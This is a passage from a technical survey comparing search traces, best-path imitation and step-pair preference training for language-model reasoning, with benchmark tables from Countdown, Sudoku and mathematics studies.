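| Correct solutions, one answer | 28.6 | 34.0 |
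| DPO | 29.1 | 34.5 |
| Backtracking data, one answer | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, no returns | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, one return | 73.5 | 64.1 |

With one answer per problem, training on backtracking data did no better than DPO on the smaller model and clearly worse on the larger one. The big gain came from choosing among 32 samples. Letting the program go back a step added only 2.9 and 3.9 points.

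Sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. When a separate reward model chose among the samples, the smaller model's accuracy was 41.3% with eight samples and 25.6% with 32. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to exploiting the reward model's errors. The backtracking model was evidently better at screening out bad continuations. But Yang and colleagues don't report results for the DPO policy with the same sampling and selection, so the 44-point gap between DPO and the full method is mostly a comparison of two ways of producing answers.

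The errors in these data also didn't come from search values. A script made them by following a wrong branch, inserting false arithmetic or using a number that wasn't in the problem. Many are easier to spot than a plausible but unhelpful step in a search tree.

### The same computation spent on sampling

Instead of writing one long search trace, a model can write several short solutions and check them. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations rather than tokens. Counting tokens would understate the compute a long trace needs, because attention computation grows with the square of the text's length. One 4,000-token trace needs about 100 times the attention computation of a 400-token solution, while ten separate 400-token solutions need only ten times as much.

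Qin and colleagues used two games, Countdown and Sudoku. For each game, they trained one model on depth-first search traces and another on the correct solutions alone. The models had 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The Sudoku puzzles started with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. They counted the solution-only model as successful if any of its samples was right.

On Countdown, sampling short solutions beat searching within a trace at every budget, but on Sudoku the order was reversed. Each test used only 200 problems, though the pattern held for models from 3 to 144 million parameters.

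The quality of the traces explains part of the difference. The depth-first search solved 57% of the Countdown problems, and the trace model was already close to that limit, so making it larger didn't help. It also made more mistakes on the problems where the original search had made more. The solutions contained no such mistakes to copy, and the model trained on them usually found an answer within ten samples. For Sudoku, the search solved about 98% of boards, so the trace model had plenty of room to improve.

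The depth of the problem matters too. A Countdown solution has three steps, whereas one of these Sudoku boards has about 60 empty cells. Suppose each uncertain choice is right 80% of the time. A solution with three such choices is then entirely right 51% of the time, and one with ten only 11%. When the model samples separate solutions, it has to start again after every error, but within a search trace it can keep the correct part and redo one choice.

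Qin and colleagues improved the Countdown traces by leaving out the last step of each attempt, which the model could apparently work out without writing it down. The model trained on these traces did about as well as the one trained on solutions. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped less. Some of the original disadvantage therefore came from the amount of detail in the traces rather than from searching in text itself.

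After reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same Countdown problems, the trace model solved nearly 70% at its longest length, compared with 57% for the search it had imitated. The solution model improved to 42.5% on its first try, but its samples became so alike that taking more of them hardly helped.

These results favor sampling more than results on most mathematics questions would, because in both games a program can easily check whether a solution is right. Without such a check, a developer has to choose among the samples by majority vote or with a scorer, and may not choose the right answer even when it is among them.

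### From MCTS traces to written reasoning

*ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics, using the kind of tree that could also supply step pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct searched each problem for 32 rounds. Each expansion produced eight candidate steps, and each candidate's value came from 16 complete rollouts. If every round expands a node, this amounts to 4,096 rollouts per problem.

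ASTRO selects a wrong answer and a right one from the search and finds the last step their paths share. The resulting text follows the path to the wrong answer, goes back to the shared step and continues to the right answer. Kim and colleagues then rewrite this sequence as ordinary reasoning, with phrases that express doubt and announce the return. Copying out the whole search in its original order would give a very long text that jumps between unrelated branches.

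They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one epoch on about 36,000 such solutions and then trained it with a modified GRPO. The scores before training can be calculated from the reported gains.

| Stage | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| After the traces | 69.6 | 55.0 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Training on the traces alone gained one question out of 30 on AIME. But Kim and colleagues also trained a version on the same problems without the search behavior, and it did worse before and after reinforcement learning. Traces therefore seem to be useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which agrees with what Qin and colleagues found on Countdown. Part of the gain from training on the traces may still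 come from the newer Llama model that wrote the trees.

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses a simpler construction for questions about images. It joins a wrong path from an MCTS tree to a right one with a fixed phrase, such as "Wait, this seems off. Let's try something else."

Both constructions use hindsight. The writer of the trace knows from the answer check that the path failed, but the working may contain no sign of what went wrong. A model trained on enough of these traces could learn that a phrase of doubt usually follows the first attempt, without learning to find errors. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), by Wang, Song and colleagues, reports that many reflections in current reasoning models are superficial, lengthening the text but hardly improving the answer.

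Turning a search into readable prose is difficult. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows traces that Gemini 1.5 wrote in the style of MCTS and of $A^*$, a search that ranks partial solutions by their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. Both are repetitive and contain steps that don't follow from the previous ones, and the MCTS trace is worse.

### The best path as a middle case

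Best-path training uses the same loss as trace training but applies it only to the highest-valued solution in the tree. In AlphaLLM-CPL, Wang and colleagues used it just before preference training. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | After the best path | After further preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.6 | 26.5 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 38.5 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
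| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 28.2 | 31.0 | 33.1 |

For Mistral-7B, imitation added 8.2 points and preference training added another 10.6. Preference training started from the imitation-trained model, so the 10.6 points measure what it adds to imitation, not what it would achieve by itself. They also include the effects of whole-solution pairs and the chosen order of training. Step pairs alone added 7.2 points.

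Some of the first gain may have little to do with search. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were base models that had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected form, so training on almost any set of sound solutions would probably have helped them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had such training, and training it on the best path added only 2.8 points on the harder MATH questions.

Imitation can help more when the search performs much better than the policy. After training their self-backtracking models, Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of search with 16 samples instead of 32 and fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions it found. Accuracy with a single answer rose by about 40 points after one round and exceeded the search's accuracy after three.

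### What each kind of training offers

No published study appears to train one policy on step pairs and another on traces from the same search trees. The DPO baseline for self-backtracking is the closest, but its wrong steps came from a script. The evidence therefore comes from separate comparisons, and some of the differences are inferred only from how the methods work.

| | Step pairs | Best path | Search trace | Basis |
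|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy practices | Choosing between two next steps | Writing one good solution | Trying, judging and going back | Follows from the training data |
| Failed branches | Steps to avoid | Discarded | Text to imitate, unless the loss skips it | Follows from the training data |
| Length of a training text | Prefix and two steps | One solution | Several attempts | Gandhi and colleagues report traces of up to 60,000 tokens for five-number Countdown |
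| Cost of an answer | Usually one solution | Usually one solution | Several attempts in one text | Qin and colleagues measured this for solution and trace models, but not for pairs |
| Effect on accuracy | Adds to best-path training in AlphaLLM-CPL | Improves all three models in AlphaLLM-CPL | Beats solutions on Countdown with one answer each, loses to equal-cost sampling | Measured, but on different models and tasks |

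Each step pair takes less compute to train on because the comparison is short, but a tree can produce many pairs, and DPO has to process both sides of each one with the policy and the reference model. If the search needs thousands of rollouts per problem, as in ASTRO, building the tree will probably take far more compute than either kind of training. The compute saved by using short pairs then matters little, but long answers take extra compute every time someone uses the model.

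A policy trained on pairs can still search if a program samples several steps and a scorer chooses among them, as SVPO does. It can also write corrections in its own text if it learned to do so earlier, but the pairs don't teach this. A developer could also combine the two methods by training a model on traces first and then on pairs that compare a useful return to an earlier step with a pointless one, although none of these studies tests that combination.

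Moon and colleagues identify context length as a limit on training with whole search traces. On harder problems, a search can run longer than the model's context window, and a solution that comes after the cutoff is useless. A step pair doesn't have to include the search that produced its label, so only the prefix and the two steps have to fit.

### Where a wrong value ends up

When a value error reverses the preference in a step pair, nothing else in the pair shows that the label is wrong. In a trace, the same error changes where the search goes. Suppose the search for 16 had wrongly favored "5 × 2 = 10" and tried four continuations of it instead of two. The trace would be longer, and the model would learn to waste more effort on that step, but the trace could still end with the right solution.

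*Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026) writes out logical searches by $A^*$ and Dijkstra's algorithm as natural language. $A^*$ given the exact remaining cost can go almost straight to the goal, while Dijkstra's algorithm, which has no estimate of that cost, explores many alternatives on the way. Better values shorten the traces used in whole-trace training, whereas in step-pair training they make the labels more reliable.

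How far later text can undo a bad choice depends on how well the model judges its own attempts. Suppose two steps have success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $p_1$ the higher. After a wrong answer, the model notices the failure with probability $d$ and tries the other step. If it never rejects a right answer, starting with the worse step lowers its chance of success by

$$(p_1-p_2)(1-d).$$

If two steps have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, a policy that can't recover loses 0.1 by choosing the worse one. If it detects half of its failures, it loses only 0.05. These illustrative calculations assume that the second attempt is as good as it would have been without the first. A real model still has the failed attempt in its context and may repeat the same mistake.

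False judgements can cancel the benefit of reconsidering. Suppose the model starts with the better step and notices half of its failures, but abandons 40% of its right answers. Its chance of success is then 0.58, slightly worse than the 0.6 it would get by never reconsidering. If it abandons only 20% of them, the chance is 0.64. A model trained on a trace that wrongly dismisses a good branch learns to make this error, even if the search later returns to that branch and solves the problem.

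The two routes also handle repaired mistakes differently. If the completer's repairs have raised a flawed step's Q-value, training on a step pair rewards the step without showing the correction. When a trace or best-path solution includes the correction, the model still learns to make the mistake but also learns how to fix it.

Experiments on Countdown give some evidence that a model trained to imitate search traces keeps the bad choices in them. Qin and colleagues' model, trained on depth-first search traces, kept the weaknesses of that search until reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. Its searches then became less like the original. Researchers have not measured how often later text corrects an error that began as a wrong Q-value. To do so, they would have to put the same wrong values into preference pairs and traces, then compare the resulting models at equal compute.
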